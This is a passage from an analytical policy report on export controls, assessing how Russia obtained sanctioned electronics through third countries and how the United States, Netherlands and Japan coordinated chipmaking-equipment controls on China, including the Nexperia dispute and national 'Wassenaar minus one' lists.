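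*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a paper from the French research institute CEPII, found much more replacement. Between 2021 and 2023, suppliers outside the coalition fully replaced the lost sales for 73% of the products on the priority list, and the dollar value of these imports rose. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) had also found imports close to their pre-invasion level, but the KSE tracker, which Hilgenstock co-authors, now finds no such recovery.

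The estimates disagree partly because CEPII's 73% gives a cheap bearing the same weight as an expensive processor, while KSE adds up dollars. But CEPII also found a rise in dollar value, so the difference in data probably matters more. KSE acknowledges that mirror statistics undercount evasion, especially through China and Hong Kong, and Egorov and colleagues found a larger fall when they used mirror statistics instead of Russian records. KSE therefore probably overstates the fall. However, Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, compared both kinds of data for five priority goods, including processors and transistors, and both showed lower values in 2024 than in 2021. The 27% estimate is the most carefully constructed, though it covers all sanctioned goods and ends in 2023.

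### What Russia pays

Higher prices mean Russia gets less for its money. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that the prices of sanctioned goods rose even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), Chinese prices for Russian buyers rose an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13% fewer, so each one cost about twice as much. Turkish exporters charged Russian buyers 25–55% more than other customers.

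The July edition of KSE's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) put the Chinese premium far higher. In 2025, Russia paid roughly 300% more for priority goods than China's other customers did. Yet across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war.

These two premiums are compatible because Chinese goods are often cheaper than the world average. Suppose a Chinese part normally costs $10 and the world average for that type is $30. If Russia pays $40, it pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. Russia also bought some goods from non-Chinese suppliers at little or no premium. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on method, and they found the overall premium had declined in recent months.

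CEPII found that prices of strategic products from countries outside the coalition rose by 122%. It attributed the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters' margins, and to a lesser extent to transport and insurance. The price figures may understate the cost to Russia, because Russian firms in surveys often rated the substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, as lower in quality.

### How goods get through

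A coalition company that has stopped selling to Russia may sell chips to a distributor in Asia without knowing that they will go on to a small trading company in Hong Kong and then to Moscow. Russia made this trade easier in March 2022 by legalising "parallel imports", which enter the country without the trademark owner's consent.

Many of these goods never pass through a coalition country. StateWatch's *At least $200M worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment reached Russia* traced more than 7,600 shipments of STMicroelectronics products through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. The shipments were worth $80.2 million, averaging about $10,500 each. The company is based in Switzerland, but most of the products came from its factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco, so European customs officers could not stop them.

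American-brand chips reached Russia by similar routes. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) reported that about 70% of chip deals worth at least $100,000 in Russian customs data for 2022 involved products from leading American manufacturers. Those deals totaled more than $740 million, including $570 million from Hong Kong and mainland China.

| Route | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | About 75–85% of Russia's reported priority imports, up from 25–30% before the invasion | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
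| Hong Kong | Largest supplier of the most sensitive chips | Risinger and colleagues |
| United Arab Emirates | About 5% of priority imports in 2023 | Risinger and colleagues |
| Turkey | Sales of sanctioned goods to Russia up 224% from 2021 to 2023 | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Armenia | Sales of sanctioned goods to Russia up 1,012% from 2021 to 2023, from a small base | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Kazakhstan | A major source of bearings and optical parts, but its published data end in February 2024 | Risinger and colleagues |

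The Chinese share includes both goods that Chinese companies made and Western goods that they passed on. Russian customs forms help separate the two because they record where goods were made and where they were shipped from. Egorov and colleagues found that goods made in the sanctioning countries accounted for about two thirds of the increase in sanctioned goods from friendlier countries. But their data stop in 2023, and Chinese substitutes seem to have become more important since.

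### What investigators find in the wreckage

Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of recovered parts, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,107 foreign components from 208 weapons by 30 September 2026. Ukraine has an interest in tighter controls, but outsiders can check many of the markings it publishes.

The age of the parts matters more than their number. Graves (2023), in *America's Hidden Tool is Hobbling Russia's War Machine with Multilateral Impact*, pointed out that most Western parts found in 2022 dated from before 2014, so Russia could have been using up old stocks. Old stocks no longer explain the parts being found. In mid-August 2026, Ukraine shot down a Geran-4 jet-powered drone containing American and European parts made earlier that year, according to an intelligence report described by Yurchenko (2026) in *Freshly made European, American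 components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*.

Russia has replaced Western parts more successfully in its older designs than in its newer ones. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reported that by May 2026, Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2 drone. In the newer Geran-4, parts from American companies still made up more than three quarters of the onboard computer, according to *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (Militarnyi, 2026). *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that 52 of the missile's 93 foreign parts were American.

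The brand name on a part does not prove who made it. A Swedish newspaper found that Russian drones contained bearings with the name of the Swedish manufacturer SKF, apparently from its Chinese factory. SKF said the bearings were counterfeit, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Torbjörn Becker on Sanctions Evasion Through Third Countries* (2025).

### Did the coalition reduce diversion?

The coalition started by asking companies to check their customers more closely. By September 2023, Axelrod said, American agents had contacted more than 800 companies that had once exported to Russia or whose parts had turned up in Russian weapons. He told exporters to be suspicious of customers such as a beauty salon that suddenly started importing microelectronics. Companies cancelled some orders after these warnings. The G7's *Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion* listed more warning signs,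 such as false customs codes and invoices split to stay below a value limit.

Governments also sanctioned intermediaries and pressed the countries those intermediaries operated from. American, British and EU officials travelled together to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Axelrod raised the transshipment of American goods with Chinese officials in Beijing.

The threat of cutting off banks had the clearest effect. In December 2023, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. A senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024. India's exports to Russia of one group of priority electronics, which had been $1–10 million a month in 2023, reached $137 million in August 2024 but fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's sales of mechanical parts to Russia also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to under $1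 million a month for most of 2025.

The same threat had much less effect on China, which remained by far the largest supplier. Some of the reported fall elsewhere may not be real, because pressure gives countries a reason to hide sales as well as to stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* reported that Russian customs recorded about 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before, but Russian companies disputed the figures. Diversion fell on several routes, but nobody has reliable figures for the total. The overall premium has declined recently, possibly because goods have been getting through more easily since the United States cut back enforcement in 2025, but KSE has not established the cause.

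### Did the controls work?

Defenders argue that the controls raised Russia's costs and slowed its production despite leaks. The evidence on costs is good. Egorov and colleagues used the accounts of more than two million Russian firms to compare those that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned with those that had not. The exposed firms lost 14% of their revenue relative to the others, and firms in science and technology lost about 20%. Exposed firms also won 31% less in government contracts by value, and competitors did not make up for their lost output. Revenue also fell at firms that had ever sold to the military, but many of those are not weapons manufacturers.

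Critics reply that Russia kept producing weapons. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported in *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* that Russia was making 3,000 jet-powered drones a month about two and a half years after it began testing them. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) presents an economic model in which banned goods pass through countries outside the coalition. The model helps explain why sanctions may achieve little, but the customs and company records are stronger evidence of what they did achieve.

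Weapons production can grow even when imported electronics become much more expensive. If these electronics account for 5% of a drone's cost and their price quadruples, the drone becomes only 15% more expensive. A government at war will usually pay that, and it can also send scarce parts to weapons factories first, leaving civilian firms short.

The defenders are right about trade and costs. Their claim about delay is much less certain, because no study compares Russia's weapons output with what it would have been without the controls. The figure of 3,000 drones does not settle this either, since Russia might have built more without the controls. The critics are right that the controls did not stop production. Simola similarly judges that the costs were real but not large enough to halt the war. Jake Sullivan hoped that controls would weaken an adversary's forces on the battlefield, but this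 remains unproven.

China's absence from the coalition probably weakened the controls most. A person close to the Russian government told Reuters that without Chinese technology Russia could not have made "a single missile". This may be an exaggeration, but the trade figures also suggest that the coalition could have done far more damage with China on its side.

### How far the result applies to China

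Most of the chips Russia needs are cheap and common. A dealer can buy a $10,500 batch from one of many distributors and put it on a plane. An EUV lithography machine is much easier to control, because ASML knows every customer and supplies the parts and engineers that keep the machine running. AI processors are in between. Few companies design them, but smugglers can hide them in a shipment, and some have used dummy servers to disguise American chips bound for China.

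But machines are not always easier to control than chips. Russia was able to increase its imports of machine tools because Chinese companies make them, although it paid about four times as much as other buyers. Controls on etching and deposition machines face a similar risk as Chinese toolmakers improve. A ban on new sales also leaves existing machines in place. KSE Institute (2026) identified Swedish measuring machines that Russian factories use to make engines for cruise missiles and military aircraft.

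Russia could turn to China, a huge manufacturing country outside the coalition, but China has no comparable outside supplier for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Controls could therefore deny China more at first than they denied Russia, but lose more of their effect later as China develops its own machines.

Even before the invasion, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods, whereas China buys a large share. Lawful trade on that scale makes controls costlier and hides diversion. KSE cannot tell from trade statistics which Western parts stay in China and which go on to Russia. If a permitted Chinese chip plant passes a machine to a banned one, trade statistics would not record the transfer at all, because the machine does not cross a border.

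Finally, the coalition's controls on Russia had a different aim from Washington's controls on China. If Russia has to pay more for a bearing, it has less to spend on the rest of the war, so a control can still be useful even when Russia gets around it. The American controls on advanced chips aim to preserve a technological lead. If China can get the chips it needs at twice the price, and is willing to pay, the higher price does little to preserve that lead.

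## The chip equipment negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, before any ally had agreed to do the same. Foreign Affairs described the controls as an attempt to freeze advanced chip production in China. The United States could not do that alone, because Chinese chipmakers also bought essential machines from Dutch and Japanese companies.

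According to Reuters, an American official admitted to reporters when the rule came out that unilateral controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. The official added that American companies could lose their technological lead if foreign competitors stayed free to sell.

Going first still served Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, because Chinese factories would have kept installing machines during long talks. It also showed allies that Washington was willing to hurt its own companies, including Lam Research, which expected to lose $2–2.5 billion of sales in 2023. Later that October, Alan Estevez of BIS said he expected a deal with allies in the near term.

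### An unpublished deal and the rules that followed

The Dutch had already made the most important concession. Since 2019, after American lobbying, they had withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. The new talks were mainly about older DUV machines and the many other tools in a chip factory.

In late January 2023, the press reported that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached an understanding after talks in Washington. None of them published a text, so outsiders have had to infer the terms from the rules that followed. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a China-wide ban on the most advanced immersion DUV machines, with licences for older models. Immersion machines shine light through a film of water, which lets them print finer patterns than "dry" DUV machines.

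Japan's rules took effect first, on 23 July 2023. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, but not for China. The list's breadth matters because Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies in deposition and etching.

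The Dutch rules followed on 1 September 2023. They covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, along with some deposition equipment. ASML could still ship immersion machines until the end of the year under licences it already held.

The Dutch rules initially did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In late 2023 BIS applied its zero de minimis threshold to them, so ASML needed an American licence to sell them to China's most advanced plants. The Dutch government put both models under its own licence requirement in September 2024 and took over the licensing decisions. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls, two and a half years after the American rule of October 2022.

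### Where the three sets of controls differ

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) spent 11 months examining the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It published its findings in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The table draws on that investigation and on ChinaTalk's account of servicing.

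| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | More than three dozen key types used only for advanced chips, and many others if they are going to certain buyers | EUV, immersion DUV, some deposition, some measuring and inspection | 23 types, from cleaning to lithography |
| Countrywide? | Yes for the key types, no for the others | Licence needed for all listed types, but some older DUV sales allowed | Licence needed for all listed types |
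| Named firms | Licence needed for any American item going to most listed chipmakers | Limits on specified tools for some buyers | Limits on specified tools for some buyers |
| Parts | Licence needed for American parts going to listed firms and advanced plants | Licence reportedly needed for spare parts and software for some DUV machines | No equivalent of the American control |
| Servicing installed machines | Licence needed at advanced plants | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |

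The three countries' export controls are most similar for the newest machines and differ most for what the committee calls "node-agnostic" equipment, which can make either ordinary or advanced chips. An American company needs a licence to sell such equipment to SMIC, but a Dutch or Japanese company often does not, because its government controls particular machines and has only limited restrictions on particular buyers. The American foreign direct product rule could extend the licence requirement to Dutch and Japanese sales, but BIS exempted both countries from it in December 2024.

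American controls also have gaps. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below. By the end of 2024, two toolmakers had filed 262 licence applications to sell to SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and refused 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not for advanced chips, but notes that Chinese plants can divert tools that work at any node to advanced production.

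### Who may repair the machines

A chipmaker depends on a toolmaker long after buying its machine. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip plants to calibrate machines, carry out preventive maintenance and replace parts. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think advanced machines in China would stop working within a year without this help. Servicing also brings in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

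The October 2022 rule also restricts services provided by Americans, so within a week ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Its other employees could continue. Suppose an advanced plant in Shanghai bought one etching machine from Lam Research and another from Tokyo Electron before the controls began. Lam now needs an American licence to send an engineer, while Tokyo Electron can usually send one without asking the American or Japanese government. Tokyo Electron therefore still earns income from servicing its machine, and the plant can keep at least that one running.

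ASML has also tried to use American supplies for this work. In 2023 and 2024 it applied to BIS for licences to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of these applications when the committee saw them. But ASML can send most items from the Netherlands without American permission.

A ban on servicing might achieve less than its supporters expect. ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers are local hires or subcontractors, who could go on repairing the same machines for a Chinese employer. Foreign parts would be harder to replace, so losing them would probably hurt Chinese factories more, especially in lithography, where they have no good domestic machine to use instead. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton,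 although a Beijing company might be able to supply one and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

### What China bought

China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in their 2024 financial years, 66% more than in 2022, before most of the controls existed. China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. In 2024, the share was 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

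ASML accounted for more than half of the increase. The revenue figures below come from ASML's annual reports, and the machine counts come from the House committee.

| ASML's sales to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| Share of ASML's total revenue | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Share of immersion DUV machines sold | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Share of dry lithography machines sold | 36% | 52% | 64% |

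Some of the surge in Chinese purchases was stockpiling. Chinese companies bought the newest immersion models until the Dutch stopped those sales, and their orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i then fell to zero. Orders for the less restricted NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. But ASML attributed much of the 2023 surge to older orders, which it could fill because customers elsewhere were delaying theirs. China was also building many plants for ordinary chips, and those plants need the same machines.

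China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, to 27% in 2025 according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ASML expects about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). The falling share is misleading because ASML's total sales are growing quickly. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026) gives a forecast of at least €44 billion for 2026, up 36%. On those figures, ASML's sales to China were nearly €9 billion in 2025 and will be about the same in 2026, below the 2024 peak but still about three times the 2022 level.

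The House committee also counted sales to restricted firms, meaning Chinese companies on at least one of three American government lists, and their known affiliates. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to firms that were already restricted fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such firms more than tripled, to $4.2 billion.

Most of these sales were probably not backfilling. ASML made $2.98 billion of them, and its main product is lithography machines, which no American toolmaker in the group sells. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is more likely to have been backfilling, since its etching and deposition tools could have replaced American ones. The committee did not show how many of these sales American companies would otherwise have won.

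American companies also sold heavily to firms that Washington listed too late. Two of the American toolmakers earned only 2% of their 2024 worldwide revenue from firms that were already restricted at the time of sale, but 20% from firms restricted by February 2025. The combined share for ASML and Tokyo Electron was similar, at 19%. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to already restricted firms fell by $900 million, while its sales to firms that Washington had not yet listed grew by more than $2 billion. The committee suspects that these new customers were standing in for the old ones, though it does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Full alignment by the allies would not have stopped these sales, because American rules allowed them too.

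### What the factories produced

The machines helped China most in making ordinary chips. According to a forecast in Just Security, China will pass Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of "foundational" chips, the kind found in cars and refrigerators. The American and allied controls were not meant to prevent this.

Advanced production has grown much less. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines by multi-patterning, which splits the pattern for one layer of a chip across several printing passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so the method is slower and wastes more chips. The House committee found that China's capacity for advanced processors had expanded only slightly since 2020 and was still a small share of the world's.

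Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 differ widely. The American government put it at no more than 200,000, and press reports put it at the equivalent of 250,000 of Huawei's best model. One analysis expected 800,000 because Huawei had a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, but expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. Even the highest estimate for 2025 is under 6% of the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy in the United States that year, many of them at least twice as powerful as Huawei's.

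Equipment controls explain only part of this gap. Lithography limits Huawei's production, but so does memory, which the United States restricts separately.

### Too slow, or as much as was possible?

Just Security argues that delay undid much of the 2023 deal. Chinese firms stocked up on machines in the months between the deal and the Dutch rules, and could keep buying the older immersion models until September 2024. They then used those machines to make chips that the controls were supposed to prevent. In October 2024, the leaders of the House committee similarly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls will lose their effect if they take a year or more to update.

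The sales figures only partly support this criticism. Orders for the NXT:1980i grew fastest after the first Dutch rules took effect, so the larger problem was that the rules left out a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch later added it to their list, but this did not end the problem. In October 2025 the House committee still described the model as barred only to certain Chinese buyers, and it wanted a ban covering all of China. Reaching the same agreement sooner would have stopped the late purchases of the newest models but not the much larger purchases of the older one.

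CSIS takes a more favourable view of the negotiations. It credits the Netherlands and Japan with significant, often discreet steps to restrict supplies and servicing to advanced Chinese plants while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. It argues that public American demands make such steps harder for the two governments to defend at home. CSIS overstates the legal obstacles. It claims that neither country can control items outside the Wassenaar lists on its own, but both did so in 2023.

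Discreet measures are hard to verify. ChinaTalk found that both governments still let their companies service machines in advanced plants, which seems to conflict with CSIS's account. But ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted firms fell slightly in early 2025. The House committee could not tell whether this was a lasting change or just timing.

Quiet diplomacy deserves credit for the most valuable controls. China has no EUV machines from ASML and can no longer buy the company's best immersion machines, and the House committee acknowledged that allied controls had helped limit advanced production. But more was probably feasible. The Dutch added the older DUV machines to their controls in 2024 and inspection equipment in 2025 without a law from Congress forcing them to, and they might have done so sooner.

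Further progress through negotiation has become harder. BIS has reduced its contacts with allies, and CSIS reports that the bureau has lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier deals. Congress is considering the MATCH Act to force allies to align their controls with US ones. In response, the Dutch trade minister said his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

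### What joining costs

China began threatening the Netherlands and Japan before their controls took effect. In March 2023, its ambassador to The Hague told a Dutch newspaper that China would not simply accept the restrictions. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it tightened its controls further. Toyota reportedly feared that Beijing would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

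The threat was credible because China had already restricted such minerals. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In December 2024, a day after BIS issued its largest package of equipment controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). Such short extensions preserve the threat, because the ban returns if China does not renew the suspension.

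China has also prepared to act against companies. In April 2026 it issued supply-chain security regulations that, according to CSIS, combine its scattered export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single system. The Netherlands is exposed because its manufacturers depend on Chinese materials and because China can punish it without confronting the whole EU.

Equipment makers could also lose the Chinese market because of the controls. In December 2025, China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. It gave Samsung and SK Hynix, which have factories there, one-year waivers to import DUV machines. CSIS estimates that Chinese companies make only about 1% of the lithography equipment the country needs, so the rule threatens makers of etching and deposition tools much sooner than it threatens ASML.

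ASML's executives argue that tighter controls will speed up this substitution. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said the MATCH Act would help Chinese competitors develop. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, said Chinese customers have no strong reason to develop replacements while they can still buy from ASML. Both have an interest in continued sales, but their reasoning is sound for private chipmakers, which would rather have a reliable foreign machine than an unproven domestic one.

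The House committee replies that the Chinese government was already pursuing self-sufficiency as hard as it could. In 2015, long before the broad controls, an official plan set targets of making immersion DUV machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds. The committee also argues that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers most, because they can replace one restricted tool at a time while foreign machines keep the rest of the factory running, whereas a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once.

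Both arguments can be right. Controls have probably done little to change the Chinese government's goals, but they have given Chinese chipmakers a reason to try domestic machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. A broad ban would do more damage at first but leave the allies with less to threaten later.

### The Nexperia case

The Nexperia case shows how an American export control can draw an ally into a conflict with China. The company is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics, not the advanced chips at issue in the equipment talks.

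BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not automatically cover Nexperia. By June 2025, American officials had reportedly told The Hague that Nexperia would face controls unless it replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and separated itself further from Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Zhang declined to resign.

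On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which applies to companies at least half owned by listed firms and would cover Nexperia after a short transition. The same day, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, last used in 1952, and gained the power to block or change decisions at Nexperia.

The Dutch government gives a different reason for its order. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), it says the chief executive endangered Europe's supply of chips by improperly transferring money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. An Amsterdam court suspended him in a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board. CSIS thinks American pressure was part of the cause. The June message and the shared date support this, though the court's independent decision suggests the concerns about his management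 were also real.

China responded on 4 October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The main one, a packaging plant in Guangdong, had handled about half of the company's global volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*. The plant finished chips that Nexperia had partly made in Europe, so European production could not make up the loss. Shipments of materials to the Chinese factories also stopped, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. The Chinese unit said it would operate independently of the Nijmegen headquarters, according to Feng and Perez in *A timeline of the Sino-Dutch row over the control of chipmaker Nexperia*.

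Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Volkswagen had to change its purchasing, and Honda halted production at plants in Mexico. The missing chips were cheap and technically simple, but carmakers cannot quickly approve a replacement for every one of them.

The United States and China settled their part of the dispute first, through a trade deal. BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, and China allowed exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November and said that day, in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), that it had been trying from the start to get Nexperia exempted from the American rule. An ally had therefore suffered much of the disruption from a rule that Washington suspended within six weeks in exchange for Chinese concessions.

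Nexperia's internal conflict has continued. In November 2026, the company was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). The Amsterdam court also ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no force in China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

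The affiliates rule may still return. The Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to end the rule's suspension in November 2026 but extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

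## National controls adopted in parallel, without Russia's consent

The Dutch and Japanese chipmaking rules of 2023 covered machines that Wassenaar had not listed. Other governments have since added quantum computers, advanced chips and related tools to their national lists in the same way. Under this method, known as "Wassenaar minus one", each willing government uses its own law to impose a control that Russia could block in Wassenaar.

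The governments coordinate through similar technical descriptions, which their specialists have discussed with one another, rather than through a treaty or secretariat. They present the method as a supplement to Wassenaar. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", according to CSIS, and Norway stressed that its controls would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones. American law treats these controls as provisional, because it requires the government to keep trying to get the items added to the multilateral lists.

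### The run of national lists

Spain was early to act, adding quantum computing and additive manufacturing to its national controls in May 2023. American and EU officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024 but reached no formal conclusion, and governments adopted controls one by one. The dates below come from CSIS, which uses the announcement date for some controls and the effective date for others.

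| Date in 2024 | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computers and advanced chips |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computers, chips and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computers and advanced chips |
| 1 July | Italy | New national list, with stricter controls on chips and quantum technology |
| 1 August | Spain | Stricter dual-use rules |
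| 14 August | Australia | Updated list of defence and strategic goods |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around transistor technology and additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Chips, quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

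The American, Dutch and Japanese changes came within three days of one another, and the timing was almost certainly not a coincidence. BIS said its rule followed extensive discussions with international partners.

The European lists mostly do not single out countries. Unless an entry provides otherwise, an EU member's national list applies to exports to every destination outside the EU, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Licensing officials therefore decide, sale by sale, which listed items China can buy.

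### What allied law permits

All the main allies can control items outside the multilateral regimes, but most of their other powers are much narrower than those of the United States. The table draws on findings from CSIS and the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), which describes how member states apply the EU's dual-use regulation.

| | Adding items outside the regimes | Restricting named buyers | Restricting unlisted goods by their use |
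|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Cannot impose such controls on members without their agreement | Only through sanctions | Common rules on weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and surveillance technology |
| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 of the EU regulation | Only through EU sanctions | EU rules, without the stricter test based on suspicion |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 9 | Only through EU sanctions | EU rules, without the stricter test based on suspicion |
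| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but more limited than the American Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but more limited than the American Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |

Article 9 lets an EU member control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch official can then refuse a licence for that item because of the buyer. To stop the same buyer from purchasing an item that no list covers, the official generally needs EU sanctions or evidence of a prohibited use. As of CSIS's 2025 survey, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the Entity List does.

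The EU's rules on use also vary between members. Sixteen of the 27, including Italy and Sweden, require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter has grounds to suspect a prohibited use, though Belgium does so only in part of the country. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the 11 that do not. An Italian company that suspects its unlisted sensors are going into a missile must apply for a licence. A German company with the same suspicion does not have to apply unless the authorities notify it that it needs a licence.

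None of these powers is as broad as the American control on goods for advanced chip production. To block the export of an unlisted spare part, most allied governments would have to connect it to a weapon or a military user.

The lack of an allied foreign direct product rule matters when companies can move production. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, but it defeated the purpose of the control.

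Some allies have other laws that partly fill these gaps. South Korea has repeatedly used its law on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to mainland China, even when the know-how had no link to weapons. Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from supporting China's chip industry through several rules outside its export control system. Japan's economy ministry proposed in April 2024 to strengthen its controls on unlisted goods for conventional weapons and to give companies clearer warning signs of risky sales.

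### Can the Netherlands and Japan act outside Wassenaar?

Allies can adopt national controls in parallel without Russia's consent, although *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by CSIS, claims they cannot. Allen and Goldston's survey, also for CSIS, identifies the laws that both governments used in 2023.

The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it issued its rules on chipmaking equipment in June 2023. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, so neither country needed a new law. *New Momentum, Old Problems* also acknowledges that EU members retain the authority to develop and enforce their own export controls, which is hard to reconcile with its claim about the Dutch.

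The mistaken claim is partly right, because both governments' legal powers are limited. They can add a type of machine to a list, but they could not copy the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule under the powers they used in 2023. They might also need legislation to join a new body with binding rules. But these limits cannot explain why they left particular machines off their lists. Their reluctance to hurt their own companies or provoke China is a better explanation.

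### How Washington frees trade with countries that match its controls

A new national control can hinder trade between allies. If the United States requires a licence to export quantum computers to any country, its companies need one even to supply a laboratory in an allied country. BIS addressed this problem in September 2024 with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes it as part of a new framework for controls that the United States and its allies adopt outside a multilateral regime.

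The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) sets out how the system works:

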